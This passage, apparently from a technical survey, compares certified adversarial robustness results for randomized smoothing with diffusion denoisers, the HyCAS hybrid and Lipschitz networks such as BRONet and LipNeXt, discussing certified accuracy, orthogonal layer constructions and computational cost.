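| HyCAS | 72.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 24.8 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 79.9 | 69.6 | 51.6 | 36.0 | 25.5 |

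The lead is 14 points at radius 0.5 and less than 1 point at radius 2. The denoising system also used fewer noisy copies, 10,000 per image compared with 100,000. But its diffusion model and its vision transformer, pretrained on extra images, give it advantages unrelated to the certificate. HyCAS starts from a ResNet-50 and enlarges it from 23.3 to 102.7 million parameters. The comparison shows which system certifies more, but not how well a denoiser would work with a classifier that has Lipschitz layers.

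The smoothing results are probabilistic certificates for one fixed classifier, whereas HyCAS's certificates are estimates, so even its leads over the CIFAR-10 denoiser at radii 0.75 and 1 may not be real. LVM-RS raises the denoiser's results by up to 3 points, though its certificates have the gap described earlier.

The SLL row also needs caution. Dhar and colleagues list two results for each Lipschitz network, one for each noise level, although a deterministic certificate uses no noise. They also report about 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet for SLL and for LOT, another Lipschitz design, which is higher than their figure for ordinary smoothing. But Hu and colleagues describe earlier Lipschitz networks as underfitting even CIFAR-100 and degrading markedly on ImageNet.

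### The strongest Lipschitz networks

SLL and LOT are no longer the best networks of their kind. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced BRONet, which gets exactly orthogonal weights from a short formula:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged, so it preserves Euclidean norms. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately to each frequency after a Fourier transform. Trimming the padded edges afterwards can slightly reduce the output's norm, but the certificate remains valid.

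The exact formula matters because approximations can invalidate the guarantee. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, which approximates a matrix square root step by step, can lose its orthogonality when the parameters are badly scaled. SOC, which cuts off an infinite series, can also produce layers with a Lipschitz constant above 1.

BRONet's loss function addresses a different problem, which is that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot fit every training image with a large margin. An earlier loss rewarded margins directly, but the reward could dominate the gradient. The new loss aims to give most images a moderate margin instead of pushing a few to very large ones. Lai and colleagues report the best certified accuracy of any Lipschitz network at the time with a reasonable number of parameters.

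Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt, their billion-parameter network, by updating its orthogonal matrices directly. An exact update multiplies a matrix by a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because the steps are small, two to four terms of the exponential's series are enough, and for the smallest steps this approximation changes lengths by less than one part in a million. At the end of every epoch, a singular value decomposition restores exact orthogonality, so the errors do not build up. Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising with model size, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks gained little beyond a moderate size.

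Comparing these networks with hybrids is hard because the two literatures use different radii. Work on Lipschitz networks usually reports CIFAR-10 results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), while work on smoothing uses multiples of 0.25. The three-way test includes the smaller radii, but its Lipschitz network is far from the best available. Computation is easier to compare. A Lipschitz network needs one pass per certificate, which Brau and colleagues call the least computation currently known for a guarantee. Even with two billion parameters, LipNeXt needs far less computation per certificate than a HyCAS network that runs 100,000 times.

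Under the linear formula, adding noise to such a network lowers the combined constant by at most 21%. If noise left the margins unchanged, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 could therefore rise at most to what the network alone achieves at radius 0.40. For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying 0.5 at the best noise level requires a total weight r of at least 0.56, and therefore noise of at least σ = 0.32. Cohen and colleagues showed that ordinary smoothed classifiers lose much of their clean accuracy at that level. A Lipschitz network that fits clean images poorly has little capacity left to learn noisy ones. LipNeXt may have more spare capacity, as it still improves with size, but averaging over 10,000 noisy copies would multiply the computation needed to run a billion-parameter network by 10,000.
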